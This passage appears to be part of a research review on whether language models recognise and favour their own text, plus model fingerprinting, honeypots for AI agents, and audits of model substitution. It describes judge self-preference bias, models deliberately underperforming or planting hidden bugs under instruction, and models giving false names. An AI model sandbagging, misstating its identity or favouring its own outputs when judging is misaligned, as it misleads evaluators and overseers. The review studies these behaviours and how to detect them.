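The two studies differ mainly in which names the judges defaulted to. Most of Bai and colleagues' judges chose GPT or Claude, whereas the GPT and Llama judges in the other study mostly chose their own family. Some judges' defaults changed with the material. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 91% of GPT's chat replies but at most 18% of Claude's, while on moral situations it identified every Claude answer and none from other models.

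### What a model does with a name

Telling a model another model's name can affect its behaviour even when it couldn't have worked out the name from the text. In another of Choi and colleagues' experiments, one model explained a maths problem and a second model solved it from the explanation alone. The explainer was told either the solver's name or only that it was "another agent". Across 100 problems, knowing the name raised the accuracy of weak solvers, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, by up to 10%. Accuracy barely changed for strong solvers or when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the explainer.

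Explainers gave weak solvers more structured help, such as numbered steps and equations. This suggests that they knew something about the solvers' abilities, although OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes gave Mistral so much detail that the explanation implicitly revealed the answer. Because the experiment had no condition with a false name or a plain description such as "a weak model", it can't show whether the explainers knew about Mistral in particular or just treated an old, small model as weak.

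Models also adapted to a named judge. They answered each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer. Most judges more often preferred the version written for them. DeepSeek did worse when it knew it would judge its own answers, winning 0.63 comparisons for every one it lost.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether an AI's name makes a text look better to a model, as one might expect if models take good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude. Three models marked four human-written documents out of 10, with only the stated filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Compared with a neutral or "Sergey" label, an AI name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's marks by 0.12 on average but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.09 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20.

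The judges did not consistently favour their own family either. Sonnet scored one document 0.75 higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 lower. But all three AI labels were famous, so comparing "Claude" with a lesser-known model's name would better test the hierarchy in Bai and colleagues' traces.

### Models that get their own name wrong

Some models misidentify themselves. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each, nine always gave the right family, but GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a blog post, reports a larger survey of 102 models, using 32 prompts. The results list 38 models that named another language model at least once, though the introduction gives 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%. Kimi K2.5 was second, at 39%, and sometimes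 introduced itself as Claude in response to "hi".

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) already described models that claim another model's name or abilities, or direct users to another service's documentation. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

Distillation is one possible reason a model gives the wrong name, since a student model can copy its teacher's name along with its style. But a wrong name isn't proof of distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. A model with no firm identity from post-training may adopt the name of whichever assistant is most common in its data.

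This confusion makes "did you write this?" ambiguous. A model usually has no record of its earlier conversations, so it may have to judge whether the text matches the style it associates with its own name. If Kimi K2.5 identifies itself as Claude and claims a text by Claude, its answer is wrong according to the experiment's records but consistent with the name it uses. Similar reasoning may explain why GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts in Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test. They suggest that it identified itself as Claude, associated Claude with good writing and therefore claimed the good texts.

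Asking each model for its name beforehand would reveal some of these cases, but a model that answers correctly may be getting its name from a hidden system prompt. The blog survey excluded Grok 4 and 24 other models because every available provider on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, added such a prompt. Bai and colleagues also used OpenRouter, so Grok 4's correct answers in their test may have depended on one. Researchers could instead state the model's real name in every prompt. That would remove the confusion about names, but a model could still claim a text because the text fits the model's reputation.

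## Familiar wording and recognition signals inside the network

A model could favour its own text without connecting it to any name, simply because the wording is what it would have predicted. The usual measure of this familiarity is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can run it over a finished text and record the probability of each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

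perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Suppose a model reads "The shop opens early", treats each word as one token, and gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the last word were the unusual "betimes", with a probability of 0.002, the product would be 0.0001 and the perplexity would more than triple, to 10.

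Models write by choosing tokens they consider likely, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity when the same model reads it back.

### Does familiarity explain self-preference?

If judges like predictable text, they will favour their own answers even if they have no idea who wrote them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a human vote. They first measured self-preference as a difference in agreement with the voters:

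self-preference = (agreement when voters preferred the judge's answer) − (agreement when voters preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them. This 52-point difference was the largest among eight judges. The measure probably overstates a strong model's bias. GPT-4's answers won 88% of these votes, so the few votes against them may include a larger share of careless or borderline ones, which a fair judge would also disagree with more often.

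Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six judges they could test chose the more predictable answer more often, and four did so more strongly than human voters. The same four also chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers with a similar perplexity advantage, so authorship itself seemed to have no additional effect.

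That is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it comes from small open models from 2023, and only two of the four, Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, showed much self-preference. GPT-4 showed the most, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities. They also found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models favoured predictable answers more than humans did, but didn't test whether this explained any preference the models had for their own answers.

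Later results suggest that perplexity is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

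*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes a more direct test. Its judges decided whether an output met a single requirement, such as passing a unit test. The test compares how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1 for an unbiased judge. Among the quarter of all outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple writing instructions. Low perplexity therefore doesn't account for the bias in programming, although that quarter covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own code may have been the most predictable code in it.

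Familiarity could also help a model recognize its own writing, but at least one model makes little use of it. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had Llama continue passages from documents and then pick out its own continuation from a pair that included the human original. Llama's continuation had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, so choosing the more predictable text would almost always have been correct. But the correlation between perplexity and Llama's answers was −0.04, and it was at most 0.16 in all their other comparisons.

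### Replacing two words

Small changes in wording can still affect a judge's preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) gave models long passages with multiple-choice questions and asked them to answer with a short reason. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The most interesting cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, because choosing its own answer was then clearly an error. Mahbub and Feng showed each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

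They then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to identify the answer as their own, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The effect on recognition was larger for the more capable of their five main judges. For four additional judges, the results were:

| Judge | Chooses the rival's correct answer: original | After synonym swap | Identifies its own answer: original | After synonym swap |
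|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Lower quality probably doesn't explain the change. When other models judged the same edited answers, their preferences changed much less than the author model's did. Human raters also found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons of original and edited answers.

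Mahbub and Feng conclude that the swap worked by reducing self-recognition. Across their main judges, recognition and preference were correlated when the judge was wrong (r = 0.63), but the table fits this explanation poorly. Mistral Small identified its own answer only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 73% of cases, so recognition is very unlikely to have caused that preference. The swap also improved Mistral's accuracy more than any other judge's, though its recognition score barely changed.

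The code results show the same loose connection. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs written by Llama 3.3 70B without changing what they did. When Llama judged its programs against GPT-3.5's, its accuracy in the cases where its own program was wrong rose from 23% to 55%, but its self-recognition stayed at 14%. These percentages probably come from only a couple of dozen programs for each opponent.

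Another explanation is familiarity. Replacing a word in the judge's own answer with a synonym it wouldn't have chosen raises the answer's perplexity. The increase should be larger for the judge than for other models, which never found the original wording especially predictable. The judge would then be more sensitive to the edit than a third party, as Mahbub and Feng found, even without any sense of who wrote the answer. They cite this property of perplexity as a reason for trying small edits, but they don't report whether perplexity predicted which verdicts changed.

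When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, the swap raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would read like the judge's own work. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, whereas self-preference should have fallen further if wording drives it. They attribute the rise to "shared belief". Once style no longer separates the answers, they argue, the judge prefers the one it agrees with and claims it as its own.

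Agreement is a plausible cause of self-preference in general. A model that misread a passage when answering will often misread it again when judging, so its own wrong answer will look right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* reports that GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code. Some of this gap could be because GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot, but on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to pass its own code. GPT-5 could have misunderstood the problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

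But agreement alone doesn't explain why the scores rose, because the judge presumably agreed with its own answer just as much before the paraphrase. If style had been helping it find that answer, removing the stylistic cues should have lowered its recognition score or left it unchanged. Since the score rose, something in the rival's original wording must have made the judge more likely to choose the rival's answer, as the quality heuristic would predict when the rival writes better.

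Alternatively, the paraphrase may have weakened the rival's argument. A model can easily lose a detail when it restates an argument for an answer it judges wrong. Mahbub and Feng describe quality checks for the synonym swaps, but none for the paraphrases. A paraphrase also doesn't necessarily remove the original author's style, since the classifiers trained by Sun and colleagues still identified the source of most paraphrased replies.

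In a further experiment, Mahbub and Feng separated the effect of agreement from that of wording by swapping the reasons. They attached the rival's reason to the option the judge had chosen, and the judge's own reason to the rival's correct option. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, whereas the two smaller ones became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that the larger judges recognised their own writing and that this recognition overrode their belief.

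A simpler explanation may be that judges in both groups followed the better argument. Larger models probably write better reasons, so a larger judge's reason would strengthen the correct option, and a larger rival's reason would strengthen a smaller judge's mistake.

Shared belief is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but these experiments don't isolate it. In a better test, a third model would rewrite both answers, and the judge would answer the question again before giving its verdict. If shared belief is the cause, harmful self-preference should mostly disappear when the judge's new answer is correct.

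### A direction that makes Llama claim a text

Experiments on answers alone can't show what happens inside the model between reading a text and claiming it. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. Researchers can record this vector and alter it while the model is running. Ackerman and Panickssery used it to look for a direction that corresponds to claiming authorship:

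1. They showed Llama 3 8B Instruct texts by itself and by humans, and asked it to choose between answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", labelled A and B. They kept 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.
2. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for human texts from the average for Llama's own texts, and scaled the difference to length 1.
3. They removed any component that also appeared when the model was merely told to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "she".

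If v is the resulting direction and h is the residual stream at some token, the two interventions are:

adding the direction: h + αv

removing it: h − (h · v)v

Here α sets the strength, and h · v measures how far h already points along v. Adding the direction in the middle layers at suitable strengths made Llama claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any of them, regardless of who the author was. For example, Llama attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist without the intervention, but replied "I think that I wrote this!" when the direction was added. Removing the direction reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%, but did not affect its answers to unrelated questions.

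Ackerman and Panickssery also used a method they call "coloring", which adds the direction to the tokens of the text but not at the position where the model answers. Coloring changed which of two texts Llama chose as its own, even though Llama answered with "1" or "2" and neither number means "mine".

These interventions show that the direction can control whether Llama claims a text as its own, but they are weaker evidence that Llama uses it to recognise its own writing. Removing the direction made Llama less likely to claim any text, its own or a human's, which is a change in response policy. To show that Llama uses the direction for recognition, an experiment would have to find that removing it makes Llama worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. The closest result comes from removing the direction from the text's tokens, which lowered Llama's confidence in the correct answer in 53%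 to 58% of trials, where no effect would give about 50%.

The direction may also represent something broader than authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. Ackerman and Panickssery derived it by contrasting Llama's writing with human writing, so it could represent the style of chat assistants in general rather than Llama's own.

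Ackerman and Panickssery's behavioural results support that interpretation. Llama's texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four datasets, and often longer than other models' texts. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, Llama lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models, but it could still tell them from human texts. In the fourth dataset, where the human texts were longer, trimming improved Llama's score because length had been misleading it.

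The pretrained version of Llama also used length, but it picked the shorter text as its own even when it had written the longer one. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat version may have learned during post-training that it writes at length, in which case its use of length would reflect genuine self-knowledge. But the quality heuristic would lead to the same choices.

When shown one text at a time, Llama's chat version gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one in 52% to 66% of pairs, depending on the dataset. A general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" doesn't affect this measure, so the model was slightly sensitive to the difference.

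### Hidden states and answers

The internal signal can be much stronger than a model's stated judgments suggest. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, single answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and finance, and asked whether they had written them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 49%.

Zhou and colleagues then took the final-layer state at the last token of texts by each author. They used singular value decomposition, a method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to choose 64 directions for the model's own texts and 64 for the other author's. They assigned a new text to the author whose directions captured more of its state. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3 8B, 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B.

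The improved scores reflect the accuracy of an activation classifier, not an improvement in the models' ability to recognise their own text. The classifier, fitted on labelled examples, predicted who wrote each text. Zhou and colleagues then pushed the model's final state towards the matching answer strongly enough that the model produced it.

This classifier's accuracy depended on the other author. It distinguished Qwen's text from human text with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 65.7%. Length and layout could explain much of the accuracy against human text, because people and chatbots usually format their answers to such questions differently.

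Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' poor answers to information lost when a large internal vector is reduced to one token. Some loss is unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why a model asked about authorship would lose the information it needs to answer. It seems more likely that nothing in training taught the model which internal pattern should lead to "yes". When Qwen was asked to tell its own text from Llama's, only 32% of its answers were correct. Unless many of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no", they must have contained some information about the author, but with the labels reversed.

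### Signatures that survive length and punctuation controls

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) controlled for the most obvious surface cues. They had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, averaged each model's activations over each summary, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the model's own summaries from human ones. The classifier's AUC was at least 0.98 for every model, even when the model read only the summary.

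Perplexity did nearly as well when the model also saw the article. Without the article, it was no better than chance for the three Llama models and worse than chance for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, perhaps because the human summaries were in Ministral's training data. The activations therefore contain information beyond how predictable the summary is.

As a stricter test, Ardoin and colleagues converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so the classifier doesn't depend on length, case or punctuation. It could still depend on word choice, which is also surface style, so the result doesn't show that the signal is about substance or a model's sense of itself.

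The signal is not specific to one model either. The classifier fitted on Llama 3.1 8B was 98.0% accurate on Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate on Ministral's. It had learned to separate AI text from human text. The classifier fitted on Ministral was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's own summaries to between 77% and 81% on those by Llama models.

A useful control would be to run the same text through a different model. Classifiers given only the words can already identify which model wrote a text very accurately, and a classifier given the activations of any network that represents those words could probably do the same. If Qwen's activations showed that Llama wrote a text as clearly as Llama's own did, reading the signal would require no self-knowledge.

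Another experiment by Ardoin and colleagues shows how a signal can be readable without being useful to the model. They added one of two random vectors to a model's activations while it was writing, then ran the finished text through the unaltered model. A classifier fitted on the unaltered model's activations identified the right vector for 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's texts, and for 89% after heavy paraphrasing. Because the vectors were random, Llama could not have learned that either was a sign of its own writing.

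### Recognising an output without its style

A model may also have evidence of authorship outside the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude said the word had been an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for the concept of bread to Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

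The word was the same in both cases, so its style can't explain why Claude's answer changed. The answer depended on Claude's earlier internal states, a causal link that a classifier's accuracy can't establish. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, and this one could help only within a conversation, because a judge that receives a finished text from a separate run can't draw on the states that produced it.

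## Identifying a model by asking it questions

In most of the experiments so far, the judge worked with replies to prompts that someone else had chosen. A judge that chooses the questions has an advantage, because it can pick ones that different models answer differently. Researchers call identifying a model this way active fingerprinting. Passive fingerprinting uses only replies to prompts that the judge didn't choose.

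The choice of question also determines what a reply can show. The answer to "Who created you?" may help identify a model even if it is false, but it reveals almost nothing about what the model can do. A hard problem with a known answer tests capability, but a correct answer won't identify the model if many others can solve the problem too.

### Security questions written by models

The first large test of model-written questions borrowed an idea from services that confirm a customer's identity by asking for, say, the name of a kindergarten teacher. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, in four steps:

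1. Each model wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it tell another copy of itself from a different model.
2. All ten models answered up to 300 questions from each writer without knowing their purpose. They did so with no length limit, within 100 words and within 250 words.
3. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, which left 50 to 200 usable questions per writer.
4. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, including its own, and picked the one it thought it had written.

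Guessing scores 50%, 33% or 20%, depending on the number of answers. To compare these results, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a judge gives every answer a random score and picks the highest. Other models' answers have an average score of 0, and the judge's own has an average of X. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, then with two answers:

accuracy = Φ(X ÷ √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge with X = 0 is guessing, and one with X = 1 is right 76% of the time. For many models, the converted scores were similar for two, three and five answers.

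Many of the questions asked about manner or preference. Some were completely open, such as a request to name any entity and describe three of its attributes, and others asked what the model would do in an imaginary situation. Other questions required a skill, such as writing a poem, explaining a concept or counting letters. Only some of these had a checkable answer, and those answers weren't graded.

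Gemini 1.0 Pro asked how many times the letter "e" appears in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The answer is three, and in the printed example only GPT-4 got it right. Five models, including Llama 3 70B, answered four, and the rest answered five, six or eight. Marking the answers to such questions would have measured a skill, though it wouldn't have helped Llama 3 70B pick out its own answer among the five.

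No model recognised itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, as the quality heuristic predicts. The models broadly agreed on whose answers were best. This pattern held under length limits and when the prompt changed from "which did you write?" to "which do you prefer?" The models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

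Some questions let particular models recognize their own answers with over 90% accuracy, but almost none let more than five of the ten models reach 70%. The successful questions often drew out a typical opening remark or a refusal. With the 100-word limit, Llama 3 70B found its own answer 67% of the time when the answer contained neither, and 88% of the time when it contained a refusal. Opus scored 62% with neither and 82% with an opening remark. Success was therefore associated with the models' manner and refusal habits, even though some questions had asked for a skill.

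The analogy with security questions is also imperfect because a customer remembers the teacher's name, but these models had no record of their earlier answers.

### Eight questions and a trained classifier

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, replaced the untrained judge with a classifier. They looked for questions that score high on the first of these measures and low on the second:

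difference between models = average distance between two models' replies to the question

instability = average distance between one model's replies under different settings

The settings include the system prompt, the randomness of sampling and any documents that an application adds to the prompt. A question is useless for fingerprinting if changing the system prompt alters the reply as much as changing the model would.

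The researchers collected about 50 promising questions, and a search procedure selected eight that worked well together. They put these eight to 42 model versions in simulated applications with many different settings. A pretrained network converted each question and reply into vectors, and a smaller network learned to predict the model version from them. It identified the correct version 95.3% of the time in applications with settings absent from training, and about 90% of the time with only three questions.

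The questions came from several families, which reveal different things:

| Type of question | Example | What helps identify the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Who created you?" | The name or company it gives, true or false |
| Training details | "What's your data cutoff date?" | An answer typical of one version, often invented |
| Harmful request | A request for bomb-making instructions | The wording of the refusal |
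| Ethical or contested question | "Is climate change real?" | A characteristic, fairly stable response |
| Malformed input | A greeting in several languages | The language of the reply and the way it handles the confusion |

LLMmap doesn't mark any of these answers as right or wrong. Phi-3-mini falsely called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, and the mistake helps tell them apart. The classifier also treats a model's stated cutoff date as just another characteristic response, though the date might reveal something true about the model's knowledge.

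Much of the information that identifies a model comes from its descriptions of itself and its refusals. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that detected and replaced both kinds of reply, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 50%. An attacker who switched to other types of question recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, also identified the models well, but the classifier needed more of them, so well-chosen questions mainly make identification faster.

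GPT-4o also wrote 30 questions for telling models apart. After the same selection and training procedure, its questions worked better than randomly chosen everyday prompts, but not as well as the researchers' own. This suggests that the main problem in the security-question experiment was interpreting the answers rather than writing the questions. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because the search procedure discarded GPT-4o's weaker questions and LLMmap could use model names, which Davidson and colleagues had removed.

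LLMmap's accuracy depends heavily on the test conditions. When the researchers left a model out of training and added only a reference fingerprint for it, average accuracy was 81%. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a harder test, tracing modified models to their originals. LLMmap's first guess was right in 5 of 22 cases, and the right model was among its first three guesses in 11. Fine-tuning can change a model's habits, so any method that relies on them is less reliable on fine-tuned models.

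### Questions that adapt to the service

A medical chatbot may refuse to answer questions about its creator or about bombs. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reports that one safety filter flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions as prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions), and another flagged four as jailbreak attempts. Filters for off-topic questions rejected 133 of 144.

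Their own method starts with a question about the service's subject and then uses its answer to choose the next test:

1. An auxiliary language model writes a question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant.
2. All the candidate models answer the same question.
3. The candidates also receive the beginning of the service's answer and continue it. The method compares their continuations with what the service actually wrote.
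4. The auxiliary model writes a follow-up question based on the service's answer. The service and the candidates both answer it, with the earlier exchange as context.
5. A program adds up the similarities in meaning and wording, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The continuation step relies on a model finding its own text predictable, as four small open models generally did in a preliminary test.

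Li and colleagues wanted a first question that would produce a fairly stable line of argument but leave room for differences in wording and detail. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921?" is too easy, because every model gives nearly the same reply, while a single model may give very different replies to a request for a romantic poem.

The test covered 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. With three initial questions, AdaptPrint's first guess was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for LLMmap. With one initial question, AdaptPrint scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. AdaptPrint's lead over LLMmap was smaller when there were only 12 candidates and the other methods could use reference replies collected under many system prompts. AdaptPrint then scored 87.0% and LLMmap 57.4%.

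AdaptPrint relies on manner and choice of content, since it measures similarity and never checks correctness. A candidate gains as much from repeating the service's mistake as from repeating its correct answer. Most of AdaptPrint's errors on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 came from unusually long replies, which lowered the measured overlap in wording. A different overlap measure corrected some of those errors but reduced accuracy across all models to 32.4%.

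Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, instead examine how sensitive a model is to a question's wording. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a prompt with synonyms and estimates how much the meaning of the reply changes. They argue that these changes reveal more about a model's parameters than a single reply does, although their proof covers only a simplified unit of a neural network. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, ZeroPrint was the strongest of the older methods, with 48.1% accuracy. Sensitivity to wording is again evidence of a model's identity, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct.

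### Identifying the model behind an attack

A company under attack by an AI agent sees only the requests that reach its own systems, so it can't question the agent directly. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with honeypots, decoy services that look worth attacking. In one, a server appears to offer the agent passwords and access keys. Before releasing them, the server requires the agent to name its model as part of the connection procedure and to write a short record of the change it is making.

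If the stated name is plausible, the system accepts it. Otherwise it relies on the writing. It counts short sequences in the agent's text, subtracts the average over all models, and picks the candidate with the most similar profile:

chosen model = the m that maximises cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

Here f is the profile of the agent's text, μ is the average profile, and Tₘ is the stored profile of candidate m.

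The system picked the right model from 15 candidates 90% of the time on one decoy and 92% on another. It uses how the agent describes itself and how it responds, and doesn't test whether the agent's statements are correct. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped identify them. The researchers also identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, from behaviour such as how long it waited for a slow reply. The system picked the right harness out of four 92% of the time.

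### Marking the answers

None of these methods measures capability. A pure capability probe would use questions with known answers and ignore everything about a reply except whether it is correct. Suppose model A answers 90% of a large question set correctly and model B answers 60%. An examiner draws 20 questions at random and passes a model that gets at least 16 right. If p is the model's accuracy:

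chance of passing = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are correct. Model A passes about 96% of the time and B about 5%, whatever their style. A terse answer counts as much as a polished one, provided that the marking itself ignores style. The same formula shows how the test can fail:

| Who answers the 20 questions | Chance of passing |
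|---|---|
| Model A (90% accuracy) | 96% |
| Model B (60% accuracy) | 5% |
| A third model with 85% accuracy | 83% |
| B, after memorising the answers to ten of the questions | 63% |
| A, deliberately giving wrong answers to a third of the questions it could get right | 5% |
| A service that sends each question to A with 80% probability and otherwise to B | 79% |

Models of similar skill are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take about 470 questions. Even then, passing doesn't show that the model is A, because any other model with 90% accuracy would be just as likely to pass.

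Keeping test questions secret prevents a weak model from doing well because it has already seen them, but it doesn't prevent a strong model from underperforming deliberately. A pass on secret questions is therefore better evidence of ability than a failure is of inability.

Follow-up questions may help detect underperformance. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked models about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They then fitted a linear classifier to the probabilities of "yes". The classifier was 93% accurate at detecting whether GPT-4o mini had been instructed to answer wrongly or to be helpful, and 100% accurate at detecting instructions to put hidden bugs in code. It was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of behaviour, so these results are weak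 evidence that it would detect a model that underperforms without such an instruction.

The same method could distinguish models of different sizes and predict which answers were correct. It uses answers that someone has already graded to learn how a model's stated confidence relates to correctness. It doesn't grade the follow-up answers.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Factual questions come closer to measuring capability alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from their answers to 1,400 questions, which range from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A model can calculate a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the founding year of a small museum, and a model with more parameters can store more facts.

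After removing ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models of known size:

accuracy = slope × log₁₀(number of parameters) + constant

A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15.9 percentage points. Reversing the formula gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy, but a difference of only 4.8 points doubles the estimate. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

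Other work also links a model's size to how much it recalls. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rises with the logarithm of size across 16 models, though recall is above the trend for Llama models and below it for Gemma and Qwen models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead gives models fragments of well-known texts and derives a minimum size from how well the models continue them.

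Refusals can still distort a test that marks only correctness. The size estimates for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, which score the same as wrong answers, and doesn't conclude that the models shrank. The test also measures only knowledge, which is one kind of capability. At a fixed size, newer models gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, but hardly improved on these factual questions.

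Wrong answers can help show which models are related. When two independently trained models both got an obscure fact wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share the same underlying model. Correct answers to the same questions can also give evidence about a model's capability.

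### Is a service running the model it advertises?

A company that resells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model on every request from doing so on only some of them, known as dilution. If ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute:

service's replies = (1 − ε) × advertised model's replies + ε × substitute's replies

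An auditor may want to know whether a service ever substitutes another model for the advertised one, how often it does so (ε), and which model it substitutes. Detecting any substitution is hard when ε is small. If ε is 5%, the advertised model will answer every question in about 36% of 20-question audits.

One approach is to run a standard benchmark and compare the score with the published one. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), this usually works when the substitute is clearly weaker. It is less reliable for quantised versions, which store a model's parameters with less precision but often score almost as high. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can also send just those to the real model. And if the provider doesn't disclose its temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, a low score may be due to the temperature rather than a substitution.

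*KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of the advertised model's knowledge. The auditor uses the official version of the model to generate candidate questions and keeps those with stable answers. Where useful, the auditor favors questions that a cheaper model answers differently. The test measures agreement with the official version, so a stable answer can be useful even if it is incorrect.

Honest providers may run the same model differently, and a false accusation would harm them. Li cites an audit by Gao and colleagues (2025) in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models had reply distributions that differed from those of Meta's official release. These differences don't prove that the 11 services were cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, because the average rate could be low even if one provider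 were repeatedly accused.

### Letting one model examine another

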